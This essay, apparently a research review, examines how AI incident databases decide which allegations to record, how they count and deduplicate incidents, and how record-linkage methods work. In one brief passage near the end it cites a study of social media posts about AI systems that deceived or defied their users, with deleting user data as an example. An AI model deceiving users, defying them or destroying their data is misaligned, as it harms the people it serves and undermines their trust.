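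### When an allegation falls apart

AIID has the clearest written policy on records that later reporting calls into question. If new reporting undermines a core premise, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop adding material or to revise the record to reflect the doubt. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, editors may need to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. They should correct errors openly and add a note explaining any change to what the incident covers.

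The guide has no rule for lawsuits that a court dismisses. This is understandable, because a judge can dismiss a suit over a missed deadline or a lack of jurisdiction without deciding whether the allegation is true. Under the nearest rule, editors continue to call the wrongdoing alleged if a company settles without admitting anything. Notes about later rulings are optional, so a record could keep the word "allegedly" for years after the case ended, with no mention of the outcome.

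AIM's procedure makes corrections harder. Its software writes an event's summary and details once, when it adds the event, and attaches new articles for only four days. Few lawsuits end that quickly, so a story about a failed lawsuit might leave the original entry unchanged and add a second one, raising the count. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would help if the software links them to the original entries.

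*AI Hacking Incidents* acknowledges that it probably got some cases wrong and invites corrections. When the newsletter examined Axis's tracker, one part of the page gave a total of 47 incidents and another gave 48. Axis may have been correcting the tracker at the time, but the newsletter could not confirm this.

Corrections also do not reach the copies of AIID and AIAAIC that researchers have already downloaded, so a study can still include an incident that the editors have since withdrawn.

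### Whether a low standard suits warnings but not statistics

A common-sense view is that databases should accept weak evidence when the aim is early warning, but not when the aim is to count. The first half seems mostly right, because checking a false alarm usually takes some hours of work, whereas ignoring a true one can lead to injuries. The main danger is that a wrong attribution leads people to pursue the wrong cause. This would do little damage in the Nebraska cases, because the remedy is to check the citations whether a person or an AI wrote them. The mistake could be more serious if investigators blamed a car's AI for a crash caused by worn brakes.

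The second half is less convincing, because a high standard also gives wrong totals. Suppose all 146 confirmed cases in *AI Hacking Incidents* are real, along with some of the other 143. Counting only confirmed cases leaves out the real ones among the 143, while counting everything includes the false ones. If at least 72 of the 143 are real, the full count is closer to the number of real cases among those reported. This would be true if about two-thirds of the "strong" cases were real, even if every "suspected" case were false.

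False cases distort the trend only if their share changes. If a fifth of the allegations are wrong every year, the totals are too high but the growth rate is correct. But that share could easily change. Before chatbots were common, a lawyer who cited a nonexistent case looked careless or dishonest, whereas now many people will assume that ChatGPT made it up. If people become quicker to blame AI, a database of allegations will show more incidents even if AI causes no more of them.

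A database can serve both purposes if it admits weakly supported cases and grades the evidence for each. A single grade may not be enough, because whether AI was used and how much the harm depended on it are separate questions. In *Smith*, the citations are certainly false, but it is unclear whether AI was used. In Costa Mesa, the officer almost certainly used the plate reader, but it is unclear how much of the harm depended on it. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades only whether the attackers used AI, so even in a "confirmed" case, the attack might have succeeded without it.

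## Where one incident ends and the next begins

Editors who agree that an event qualifies and that AI was involved still have to decide how many incidents to record. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 300 people, that could be one incident or 300. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. They ask when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, and how to count harm to many people from one model.

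A total means little unless the reader knows its unit. For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues state explicitly that they count registry records rather than articles, victims or downloads, so a campaign that leaves many traces gets one record. The three general databases use different units from one another, and one has no clear unit.

### The unit in each database

AIID counts a specific event or a "traceable episode" as one incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep adding to the original record when later sources report more victims, corrected figures, a lawsuit, a fine or an apology. An episode can last for years. Editors date it by the first documented harm, even if the public only learned of that harm from a lawsuit much later.

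Editors have also put several separate events in one record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Incident 711, about an American regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. According to the paper, reports of such crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart.

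AIM's unit is closer to a burst of news coverage, because its software adds articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage of the same incident can end up as a separate event. The software's check for similar entries can repair some of these splits, and the OECD's published method sets no time limit on it. But the check starts from summaries, and the summary of a court case may not look much like the summary of the death that led to it. The check evidently misses many duplicates, since Mengesha and colleagues found many more in AIM than in AIID.

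AIAAIC's unit is the hardest to define. The word "sudden" in its definition of an incident suggests one entry per event, but AIAAIC also records controversies, which can go on for years, and systems and datasets, which aren't events. It does not seem to have published a rule for where one entry ends. Its dates don't help much either, because when Turri and Dzombak compared the databases' fields in 2022, AIAAIC gave only a year, while AIID had a beginning and an ending date.

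Anyone counting events in AIAAIC therefore has to remove the pages about systems, or at least keep them separate. Allmendinger and colleagues gave a similar instruction to the language model that grouped their records.

### One death in five news stories

In an invented example, a newspaper reports on day 1 that a man has died after long conversations with a chatbot, and a second newspaper covers the death on day 3. His family sues the chatbot's maker on day 60. On day 90 a magazine mentions his death in an article on the trend of chatbot-related deaths. The case settles on day 400.

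| Counting rule | Count | How the stories are divided |
|---|---|---|
| News reports | 5 | Each story counts |
| AIID's guide | 1 incident | The suit and settlement join the first record; the trend article joins it too or becomes an issue |
| AIM, if the similarity check finds no matches | 4 records | Days 1 and 3 fall in one window; each later story starts a record |
| AIM, if the check matches everything | 1 record | All five stories end up together |
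| AIAAIC | Probably 1 entry, possibly more | The lawsuit could be a separate controversy, and the chatbot could have its own page |
| Allmendinger and colleagues' rule | 2 incidents | The suit and settlement belong to the death; the trend article stays separate |

The second incident in the last row is a side effect of how Allmendinger and colleagues handle trend articles. They follow AIID in treating lawsuits and fines as part of the original incident, but they also told their model to keep trend articles separate from individual cases. A trend article that passed their screen for actual harm would apparently count as a separate incident. Their count could be even higher, because their software mainly compares records dated within 45 days of each other and might not connect the suit with the death.

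If AIM dated each of its four records by its news coverage, one death would also add to the totals for at least two years, because day 400 always falls in a later calendar year than day 1. AIID's editors would date everything to the day of the death.

AIM's method can also produce too few records. Suppose seven families had sued together on day 60, and no journalist had covered the other six deaths. AIM would probably gain one record for the lawsuit. AIID's editors could create a record for each death, because Atherton and McGregor prefer separate incidents when sources independently document different victims and dates.

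### Repeated failures and variants

AIID's editors faced the problem of repeats with face recognition. By 2022, the editors had received at least nine reports about face recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, according to McGregor and colleagues. They had not recorded an incident because they were waiting for a known case in which the software misidentified a Palestinian.

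McGregor and colleagues considered treating the existence of an identification system used at checkpoints as an incident, since it affected Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. One difficulty was that the checkpoints' human operators might impose the same harms without the software. They also considered what would happen if someone reported every misidentification. Each could count as a separate incident, and editors working by hand could not keep up. Depending on its rules, a database could therefore record no incidents, one incident or thousands for the same checkpoints.

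Their solution was the variant, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. The first misidentification would get an incident number, and later ones would be variants of it. They proposed identifiers with three parts, one each for the assigning organisation, the incident and the variant, so people could still cite a particular case.

Variants were also meant to support safety testing. In a December 2022 post announcing the idea, McGregor and colleagues wrote that tests could be based on a large collection of inputs that had led to harm. They planned to start with harmful text from generative models, and they expected the number of incidents, then slightly over 400, to rise sharply as companies released such models.

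No one seems to have published a count of the variants that editors have recorded since then. Variants do not seem to have replaced separate records for repeated failures. Two years after the proposal, Paeth and colleagues were still describing variants as a "potential way to index such incidents", and AIID had multiple entries for crashes that involved the same vehicle models. Some of those crashes had different causes. One record is about a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel, and another is about Autopilot mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light.

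Version 2 of the editors' guide keeps variants but gives editors several reasons not to use them. Atherton and McGregor recommend linking two events as related incidents if the system in either one is unknown. Editors may also give a repeat its own incident number if merging it would hide distinct people, places, institutional responses or historical significance. These exceptions are broad enough to cover most repeats that make the news. For example, the two police officers who misused licence-plate readers have separate incident numbers. Their different departments would justify this even if both had used the same product.

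It is also unclear when two events involve the same system. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. If ChatGPT gave similar harmful advice in 2022 and 2026, an editor who identified systems by brand could call the second case a variant of the first, but one who identified them by underlying model could not.

Grouping similar incidents as variants of one original makes the most sense if the aim is to prevent failures. An engineer needs to know that a car can mistake the moon for a traffic light, and the hundredth example adds less than the first. But if editors applied the rule strictly and counted only the originals, a product that harmed ten people would add as much to the total as one that harmed 10,000 in the same way. The rule would also make large companies look better, because one chatbot with half the market would add one incident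 for a given failure, while ten small competitors with the same failure would add ten.

Giving every repeat its own number avoids this, but then the total depends on which repeats journalists report. They may cover the first few crashes of a new kind of car nationally and not report the fiftieth at all.

### Composite stories

A composite story is an article about a pattern or a run of cases, like the magazine article on day 90. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to record a study of a pattern as an issue if it identifies no individual cases. AIID nevertheless includes some composite stories as incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues found examples in their search on chatbots and self-harm. One was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform for conversations with invented personas. Another assessed personas that seemed designed to promote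 suicide and other harms.

AIM has many more composite stories, which Mengesha and colleagues attribute to how it gathers material. This makes sense, because news outlets cover the publication of a survey or a warning as an event.

A single record for an article that describes many cases can make a total too low or too high. If the article describes 200 new victims, counting it as one incident understates the harm. A record for an article about ten deaths that already have their own records adds an eleventh incident that never happened.

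Paeth and colleagues point out that journalists sometimes merge events into a larger narrative and leave out the details that editors need to create separate records. The composite story may then be the only public account of those events. Deleting every composite story is a reasonable way to count documented individual cases, but it leaves some real harm out of the database.

AIID's current guide deliberately allows some overlap between records. Editors may keep one record for a campaign and another for an event within it, if the event has its own date, victim or consequences that make it useful to find separately. For example, AIID has a record about Russia using AI in campaigns to erode Western support for Ukraine, and another about a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, in a Russian disinformation campaign. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to link such records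 as related incidents, but a researcher who only counts rows will count the deepfake twice if it was part of the broader effort.

### Harms with many victims

Two more invented cases show how much the choice of unit matters. In the first, unconnected users of an app make and share fake sexual images of 2,000 people on 3,000 occasions. In the second, one gang uses the same script and voice-cloning tool in ten countries to steal from 400 people in 600 frauds.

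| Unit | Deepfake app | Voice scam | Question the count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 3,000 | 600 | How often does the harm happen? |
| Victim | 2,000 | 400 | How many people does it hurt? |
| System | 1 | 1 | How many products may need fixing or removing? |
| Campaign | 0 | 1 | How many organised operations are there to stop? |

If each campaign counts as one incident, the app has none, because its users have no common plan. A police unit that tracked only organised operations would therefore miss all 2,000 victims. Counting each AI system as one incident helps a regulator decide which products to investigate, but the app then counts as one incident whether it has ten users or a million.

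Most people who ask how much harm AI does are probably thinking of victims, but victims are hard to count from news stories. Mengesha and colleagues argue that some harms, including sexual deepfakes made without consent, are common enough that researchers need population surveys rather than incident reports. A count of victims also hides repetition, since a person targeted by classmates every week for a year counts once.

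Counting events captures that repetition, but someone has to decide what an event is. For the app, an event could be making an image, sharing it, or another person forwarding it. Mengesha and colleagues require analysts to define the countable harm before they start. Their study of chatbots and self-harm counts conversations, so one user can contribute several harms.

None of the three databases consistently uses any of the units in the table. Under AIID's guide, the scam could be one incident, because the same people used the same tools for the same purpose. It could also be ten, if sources documented the frauds in each country separately, or eleven, if editors also kept a record of the whole campaign. If ten unrelated gangs had copied the script, Allmendinger and colleagues' rule would give at least ten incidents, because they count the same harm by different actors as separate incidents.

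AIID's editors could treat each further case involving the app as a variant of the first, or create a new incident for a case with its own consequences, such as a school expelling the pupils responsible. Atherton and McGregor warn against creating a record for every image or target just to increase the number of records. AIM's total would depend on how many separate bursts of coverage the app attracted.

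The unit of counting affects percentages as well as totals. Kumar and colleagues note that percentages in their registry give each record equal weight, regardless of how many people or organisations it affected. If 20% of a database's records concern voice scams, the share of victims who lost money to voice scams could be much higher or lower.

### What AIID's editors find difficult

Paeth and colleagues, several of whom have worked on AIID, reviewed its collection, then over 750 incidents, for cases that strained their methods. Their hardest case for dates is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials introduced the algorithmic parts of the process. The end of the harm is also hard to date, because many children went into foster care. Editors could count the scandal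 as one incident or count each family's case separately. AIID records it as one, Incident 101.

Under version 2 of the guide, editors should date an ongoing episode from its earliest documented harm, which partly solves the dating problem. This gives the scandal a starting date, though an uncertain one, but a chart of incidents by starting year would still put the whole scandal in a single year. Analysts could instead count the episodes under way in each year, but they would need ending dates, which are often unknown.

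Some harms have no identifiable victim. Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more content about election fraud to users who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues were unsure whether those users had been harmed as individuals, but they saw a considerable danger to society. In 2024 they wrote that AIID indexed such cases as incidents.

Version 2 seems stricter. Under it, editors should treat a statistical disparity with no identifiable events as an issue, so they might classify the YouTube story differently today. If AIID records fewer incidents of this kind from now on, the new guide could be the reason.

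Another difficulty is missing information, such as how many people a system harmed. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that outsiders cannot see from facts that nobody can recover, for example because someone destroyed the logs. Facts of the second kind would stay missing even if a law required companies to report everything.

They suggest several remedies:

- **Grouping repeats:** databases need a quick way to relate similar incidents, such as variants.
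- **Specialist databases:** experts can handle a common type of harm separately, as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database does.
- **Confidence labels:** the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which classifies the technical causes of AIID's incidents, marks each label as "known" or "potential" and keeps the supporting text and the annotator's reasoning.
- **Better instructions:** repeatedly revising definitions and examples reduced disagreement among annotators who used CSET's harm framework, although it did not eliminate it.

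The confidence labels seem the most useful of these for missing facts, because editors can raise or lower them as evidence arrives. But they take work to apply, and at the time of the review, annotators had applied that taxonomy to only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the collection. Long episodes are especially hard to label, since a company may replace the model or add safeguards partway through, and each change can bring a new cause of failure.

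None of the remedies settles whether the Dutch scandal is one incident or thousands. Specialist databases can make comparisons harder, because each may use a unit that suits its subject. A database of political deepfakes could sensibly count videos, and a database of benefits decisions could count families, but adding the two totals would not give a meaningful number of incidents.

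## Finding the same incident in different databases

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim the reduced fare for bereaved passengers after flying. AIID, AIAAIC and AIM each have a record of the case, and the data for *When AI Fails, What's Next?* includes all three. Anyone who combines the databases without removing duplicates will count this case three times.

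Record linkage means deciding which records in different databases describe the same incident. It is easier for hospitals, which can match patients by name and date of birth. AI incidents have no such details, and even their dates can differ between databases. AIID's editors date an incident by its first harm, while AIM's records use the date of the news coverage. The Air Canada customer used the chatbot in November 2022 and won his case in February 2024, so the incident's dates in the two databases could be 15 months apart.

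### From pairs to groups

Linkage programs compare records two at a time, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of records. The 9,705 records in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* make about 47 million pairs. Most programs therefore begin with a quick test that rules out nearly all of them, for example by discarding pairs whose records are from different years. A real match that fails this test is usually lost, because no later step examines it.

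The program then scores how similar the records in each remaining pair are, and treats pairs above a threshold as matches. Researchers need hand-labelled pairs to check how often the program is right. With these they can calculate precision, the share of the program's matches that are real, and recall, the share of real matches that the program finds.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, built a large collection of news reports on AI harms and tested their matching program on reports from AIID and AIAAIC. They had first merged the two databases' overlapping records, using text similarity and then manual review. Two reports counted as a real match if they belonged to the same merged record. The published rates imply roughly these results for 244,489 pairs:

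| | Same incident | Different incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Program matched them | 7,570 | 7,390 |
| Program kept them apart | 1,640 | 227,890 |

Precision was 0.506, so about half of the program's matches were wrong. Recall was 0.822. The program classified 96.3% of all pairs correctly, but this figure is not very informative because nearly all the pairs described different incidents, and a program that never matched anything would have classified 96.2% correctly. The test was hard because the non-matching pairs were reports that already looked similar.

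The matched pairs must then be combined into groups. The obvious rule is to treat A, B and C as one incident if A matches B and B matches C, but a few false matches can then join thousands of unrelated reports. When Zhang and colleagues tried this rule in preliminary experiments, they got a single group of more than 260,000 reports, almost as many as the 264,776 in their final collection. They switched to a stricter rule, under which a report can join a group only if the program has matched it with every report already there.

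The stricter rule prevents most false merges, but it also splits real incidents. On the test data, the program sorted reports of 351 incidents into 476 groups, 36% too many. The main published score, 0.895 out of 1, reflects little of this splitting. It pairs each real incident with one group and measures how well their reports overlap, so small extra groups barely lower it. If an incident has ten reports and the program puts nine in one group and one in another, the incident still scores about 0.95, even though it is now counted twice.

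Zhang and colleagues recommend counting groups rather than articles, which is clearly better than counting 264,776 reports. But if groups outnumber incidents in their full collection by the same proportion as in the test data, its 54,386 groups represent about 40,000 incidents.

### Weighing agreement between fields

In 1969, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published what is now the standard method for scoring a pair of records. For each field, it uses the probability m that the field agrees when the two records describe the same incident, and the probability u that it agrees when they describe different incidents.

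Records of the same incident often disagree. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One headline reports 54 workers treated and another reports 24 sent to hospital. Both can be right, but a program comparing the two numbers would find a disagreement.

If a field agrees, its weight is log₂(m/u). If it disagrees, its weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The score for the pair is the sum of the weights, and each extra point doubles the odds that the records match. The probabilities in this example are invented:

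| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.80 | 0.05 | +4.0 | −2.2 |
| Country | 0.80 | 0.20 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Dates within a week | 0.64 | 0.02 | +5.0 | −1.4 |
| Victim's name | 0.50 | 0.0005 | +10.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose two records agree on the company, the country and the date, and neither names a victim. Their score is 11, which multiplies the odds of a match by 2¹¹, or 2,048. But if only one pair in 10,000 is a real match, the odds rise from 1:9,999 to 2,048:9,999, a probability of about 17%. If both records also named the same victim, the probability would be over 99%.

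If one record describes a death and the other describes a lawsuit about it a year later, the company, country and victim agree but the dates do not. The date mismatch lowers the score to 14.6, which makes the probability of a match about 70%. In Fellegi and Sunter's method, a person checks pairs that score between two thresholds, and this pair would be a good candidate.

Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, which they often aren't. Most records about Tesla crashes also concern the United States, so once two records agree on Tesla, agreement on the country adds less evidence than its weight in the table. Agreement on the company is also weaker evidence of a match when both records name OpenAI than when both name a small start-up. More elaborate versions of the method can account for both problems.

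### Comparing the wording

AI incident databases have few fields in common, so programs often compare titles and summaries instead. A common method is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a word more weight if it appears often in one text and in few of the others. In a simple version, the weight is the number of times the word appears in the text multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the total number of records and n is the number that contain the word.

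In a hypothetical database of 1,000 records, "airline", "refund", "bereavement" and "tribunal" each appear in 10 records, so each has a weight of log₁₀(1,000/10), or 2. The word "chatbot" and the other ordinary words below each appear in 100, so each has a weight of 1. Words that appear in every record, such as "to" and "over", have a weight of zero.

Cosine similarity turns these weights into a score for two texts. The program multiplies the two weights of each word the texts share and adds up the products. It then divides the total by the "length" of each text, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The score is 0 if the texts share no weighted words and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions.

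Take these invented titles:

- A: "Airline chatbot promises bereavement refund"
- B: "Tribunal orders airline to pay refund over chatbot advice"
- C: "Chatbot insults delivery customer"
- D: "Passenger wins compensation after AI misstates fare policy"

A and B share "airline", "refund" and "chatbot", which contribute 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. Their vector lengths are √14 and √16, so the similarity is 9/(3.74 × 4), or about 0.60. A and C share only "chatbot" and score about 0.13. A and D could easily describe the same case, but they share no words and score zero.

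Newer methods use neural networks to turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings would probably place D close to A, but they may also place reports about two different airline chatbots close together because their stories are alike.

### How three databases became 9,001 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues needed one list of incidents to compare with companies' filings, so they combined AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They took AIID's records as of 1 September 2026 and the other two databases' as of 8 September. Their published codebook gives the procedure:

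1. The software joins records that share an AIID identifier or the web address of an article.
2. A language model reads the summary of each AIM event that no AIID or AIAAIC record covers. It keeps the event only if harm occurred and AI contributed to it, and it drops ordinary malware and IT failures.
3. The software forms candidate clusters of records that are dated within 45 days of each other and whose titles and summaries have a TF-IDF similarity of at least 0.2.
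4. A language model reads the titles, dates and summaries in each cluster and divides the records into incidents.
5. Records from AIID and AIAAIC get special treatment, because human curators chose to create them. The model may not merge two of them while dividing a cluster. It compares them separately, in pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3. It also compares groups from different clusters that may be two halves of one incident. If its verdict on a pair is "same", two more runs judge the pair without seeing that verdict, and the majority decides.
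6. Each incident takes the identifier of its AIID or AIAAIC record if it has one, and otherwise that of its earliest record.

The result was 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the curated databases, AIID and AIAAIC, including incidents that also appear in AIM. The other 6,129, or 68% of the total, came from AIM, and the procedure found no curated record for them. They include any AIM records that repeat a curated incident but that the software failed to match.

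Most steps in the procedure favour keeping records separate. The model's instructions are to do so whenever it is unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This makes sense if people will read the records, since they can spot a duplicate but not an erased incident. When the records are counted, however, nobody sees either mistake, and the rule raises the total.

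The voting also makes the method more likely to keep records apart, because only pairs first judged "same" get the two extra runs. Suppose the model judges 90% of pairs correctly and its runs make independent mistakes. Records of different incidents would be merged 1.9% of the time, down from 10% with a single run, but records of the same incident would be kept apart 10.9% of the time, up from 10%. If all three runs voted on every pair, each mistake would happen 2.8% of the time. The runs' mistakes probably aren't independent, since a confusing summary is likely to confuse the model every time, so the extra runs may help less than in this example.

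The 45-day window is a quick first test in this procedure, and it may be the largest source of missed matches. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date in the database, in cases where they knew both. If one database uses the first date and another uses something like the second, the two records will often be too far apart to share a cluster. The Air Canada records would be too far apart if AIID dated the case to the conversation and AIM dated it to the ruling. The software could still compare them if both databases cited the same article, or if it selected their groups for comparison across clusters. The codebook doesn't explain how the software chooses those groups.

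Imprecise dates make matching even harder. AIAAIC often gives only a month or a year. Allmendinger and colleagues found 929 incidents with such dates and could refine the dates of 528 from the articles, but it is unclear whether they did so before forming the clusters. If the software treated "2024" as 1 January 2024, a story from March 2024 would fall outside the time window.

The procedure can also merge records of different incidents. A shared article is strong evidence that two records match, but not proof, because one article can describe several incidents. Russo and colleagues note that each report in AIID belongs to at least one incident, so a report may belong to several. If two records about different deaths both cited the same magazine article on chatbots and suicide, the first step as written would join them before the language model step. The codebook includes no exception for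 such articles.

Some records are hard to match because they describe more than one event. One AIAAIC record in the study's examples describes how Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posted a strange image to users' feeds in August 2023. It also mentions a test from that April in which the chatbot gave inappropriate advice to minors. If another database had a separate record for each event, both would partly match this one, and the software could either merge the two events or leave some of the information duplicated.

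### Whether the grouping is accurate

Allmendinger and colleagues report no precision or recall for the grouping. They did test the model's incident labels, such as the type of risk, and found close agreement with a human coder on 100 incidents. But the model and the human both labelled incidents that the software had already grouped, so they could have agreed perfectly even if the software had split one incident into two.

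The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose program used a similarly cautious rule and made 36% too many groups. That figure doesn't apply directly here because they grouped individual news reports with a trained neural network, while Allmendinger and colleagues grouped database records with a much more capable language model. But it does show that a cautious procedure can inflate a count substantially while scoring well on other measures.

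A researcher could estimate how many of the 6,129 AIM incidents also appear among the 2,872 curated incidents by drawing 200 AIM incidents at random and searching the curated set for each one by hand. If 20 matched, the estimate would be 10% of the AIM incidents, or about 610. Allowing for sampling error, the true number would probably lie between about 360 and 870. Finding AIM records that repeat each other would need a second search.

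Allmendinger and colleagues also don't report how many incidents appear in two or three of the databases. They released their data as the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus, and a list of the source records behind each incident would make the overlap easy to calculate. The codebook names many of the corpus's tables, including those for evidence, companies and filings, but doesn't mention such a list. The identifiers don't show the overlap because each incident keeps only one, so an incident with an AIID identifier might also be in AIAAIC and AIM, or in neither.

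Researchers can use the overlap between databases to estimate how many incidents none of them recorded. If the matching software overlooks real matches, the overlap looks too small and the estimate comes out too high.

Keeping a record of merges is fairly easy. *genai incidents*, an open-source collection that draws on AIID, AIAAIC and AIM among other sources, publishes a file of the identifiers it has removed in merges, so a user who has cited an old identifier can look up the record that replaced it. Other people can also use the file to check the merges and undo any that are wrong.

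### Pooling the records without matching them

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* took a much simpler approach. It pooled one article for each of the 9,705 records, 7,027 of them from AIM, and left the duplicates in. It describes the pooled set as a unified corpus but reports the main results separately for each database.

Whether this is good enough depends on the question. The study mainly aimed to find out what kinds of response follow an AI incident, such as withdrawing a product, paying compensation or denying responsibility. Duplicates do little harm there, because counting the Air Canada case three times doesn't create a new kind of response. In the separate results for each database, the case also appears only once unless that database repeats it.

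Extra records of the same incident can help because their articles may contain different details. For the Air Canada incident, the AIID article reports that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, the AIAAIC article gives the amount of the award, and the AIM article mentions that the airline had promised to update the chatbot but had not granted the refund.

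Duplicates matter more when someone adds up the results. The study found 288 labels for avoidance or denial across the three databases, but we can't infer the number of denials from that total. If a company denied responsibility for one incident and all three databases covered it, that denial could account for three of the 288 labels.

Agreement between the databases is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples, because the same incident can appear in more than one. The response types that the researchers added to an existing list made up 36.9% of labels in AIID and 37.1% in AIAAIC, but some of this agreement may come from labelling the same incidents twice. Nobody matched the records, so how much is unknown. In case studies of five types of incident, including invented legal citations and false accusations about real people, the researchers found at least one case of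 each type with records in more than one database. These cases are famous, though, and the overlap among obscure ones is presumably smaller.

Counting the same incident more than once can distort percentages as well as totals. If famous incidents are more likely to be in all three databases, pooling the records gives them extra weight. Famous incidents are probably also more likely to lead to lawsuits and fines. The share of pooled records with a legal response would then be higher than the share of distinct incidents with one, even if every label were correct.

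### Matching new reports to AIID's incidents

AIID's editors face a smaller version of the same problem whenever someone submits an article, because they have to decide whether it describes an incident already in the database. Russo and colleagues tested a program that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report, so that an editor only has to look at the top few.

They used AIID's data from 28 October 2024, leaving out issues, which gave them 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They trained most of the models on three-quarters of the data and kept 475 examples for the final test. The main measure was how often the correct incident appeared among the program's first three suggestions:

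| Method | How it compares texts | Correct incident in top three |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words, with more weight for rare ones | 58.4% |
| BM25 with T5 | The same, plus search phrases that a language model generates | 70.4% |
| Better of two cross-encoders | A neural network reads both texts together | 66.6% |
| Best of three sentence transformers | Embeddings of each text | 98.2% |

The best model usually ranked the correct incident first when it had both the title and the body of the article. It ranked the correct incident in the top three only 77.2% of the time when it had the title alone. The length of the article made little difference.

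BM25's poor result suggests that other methods that rely on shared words may also miss matches, including the TF-IDF step that Allmendinger and colleagues used. The comparison is loose, because a similarity threshold of 0.2 lets through many more candidates than a list of three. But any threshold above zero will miss a pair of summaries that share no weighted words.

Russo and colleagues also trained the best model on growing amounts of data, starting with the oldest reports, to imitate the database's growth. Performance improved less consistently than they conclude. Top-three accuracy rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 94.0%, fell to 88.3%, and then rose to 95.3%, where it stayed when they added the last batch. Top-ten accuracy was 97.5% at both the beginning and the end.

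The 98.2% overstates how well such a tool would work in daily use, because every report in the test belonged to an incident that was already in the database. Each of the 815 incidents must have had a first report, so roughly a fifth of the 3,805 reports would have had no correct match when they arrived. The program would still have offered a ranked list for them. Russo and colleagues did not test the separate task of recognising that none of the suggestions is right.

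The test may also have been easier than matching across databases. AIID's editors write an incident's title and description from the reports they have. If an incident's only report was in the test, the program was comparing an article with a summary of that same article. An AIM record of the same incident could be based on different articles, written in another language and published a year later.

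Still, this experiment suggests that embeddings can find the right candidates well. An editor who sees three likely incidents can decide in a minute or two whether one of them fits. The same tool could suggest AIID incidents for each AIM record, and a person or a stronger language model could make the final decision.

### Which mistakes cost more

A missed match leaves two records of one incident, and a false match merges the records of two incidents into one. If the two errors are equally common, they cancel out in a simple count of incidents. A procedure that makes many errors of both kinds could therefore produce a more accurate count than a careful one that makes only one kind, although its individual records would be much less accurate.

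Mengesha and colleagues argue that overcounting is not a serious problem for most kinds of harm, because so many harms go unreported that even an inflated count is probably a reasonable lower bound. This seems right for someone who wants to know whether a harm is common enough to worry about. If a database has 300 records of voice scams and 50 are duplicates, the real number of scams is almost certainly far above 300.

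Duplicates can distort comparisons between types of incident because they are not spread evenly. A death that leads to a long lawsuit can leave several unmatched records, while a scam that makes the news for one day leaves only one. If there were 100 deaths and 100 scams, with an average of 1.5 records per death and 1.05 per scam, the database would show about 43% more deaths than scams.

False matches do more damage to people who study individual incidents. If software merged the records of two crashes that involved the same model of car in the same week, the result could combine the speed of one car with the injuries from the other. An engineer looking for the cause would then be investigating a crash that never happened. False matches also tend to affect repeated failures most, because their descriptions are the most alike.

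Any fixed rule will make some of these mistakes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI systems that deceived or defied their users, shows how a little human work can reduce the worst of them. The researchers started with 895 posts and grouped those with similar wording. They then merged groups if the texts were similar enough and involved the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, within 60 days. This could easily merge the experiences of two users who lost their files in the same month. The researchers acknowledge that their final count could be slightly too high or too low.

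They also checked 14 viral incidents by hand, because those had attracted the most posts and could have inflated the count the most. The same approach would work for AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. A person can't check all 47 million pairs by hand, but could go through the few hundred most heavily reported incidents in several days and remove a large share of the duplicates. Software would still have to match the obscure incidents.

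## Translating between harm categories

After merging duplicate records, a researcher still needs a common set of harm categories to count the incidents that caused a particular kind of harm. For example, AIM has a category called psychological harm, but the MIT categories that AIID uses include nothing similar. AIAAIC's closest category is harm to individuals, which presumably also includes physical injuries. The researcher can either reread the articles and relabel every incident or use a crosswalk, which is a table that translates one scheme's categories into another's.

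### What each scheme sorts by

Sidhu and colleagues point out that some schemes classify why an incident happened and others classify what harm it did. AIID hosts both kinds, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

Under CSET's framework, analysts classify harm as tangible or intangible and decide whether it has occurred or might still occur. They also sort it into kinds, such as financial loss or human-rights violations. If an AI system treated people differently because of a protected characteristic, they record which one. Race is the most common in the AI Incident Database's charts, with 43 incidents.

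Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) covers technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for (such as face recognition), how it worked (such as a transformer neural network) and what went wrong inside it (such as bias in its training data). They mark each label as "known" or "potential".

The MIT AI Risk Repository has two schemes. In the causal one, coders record whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The domain scheme has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

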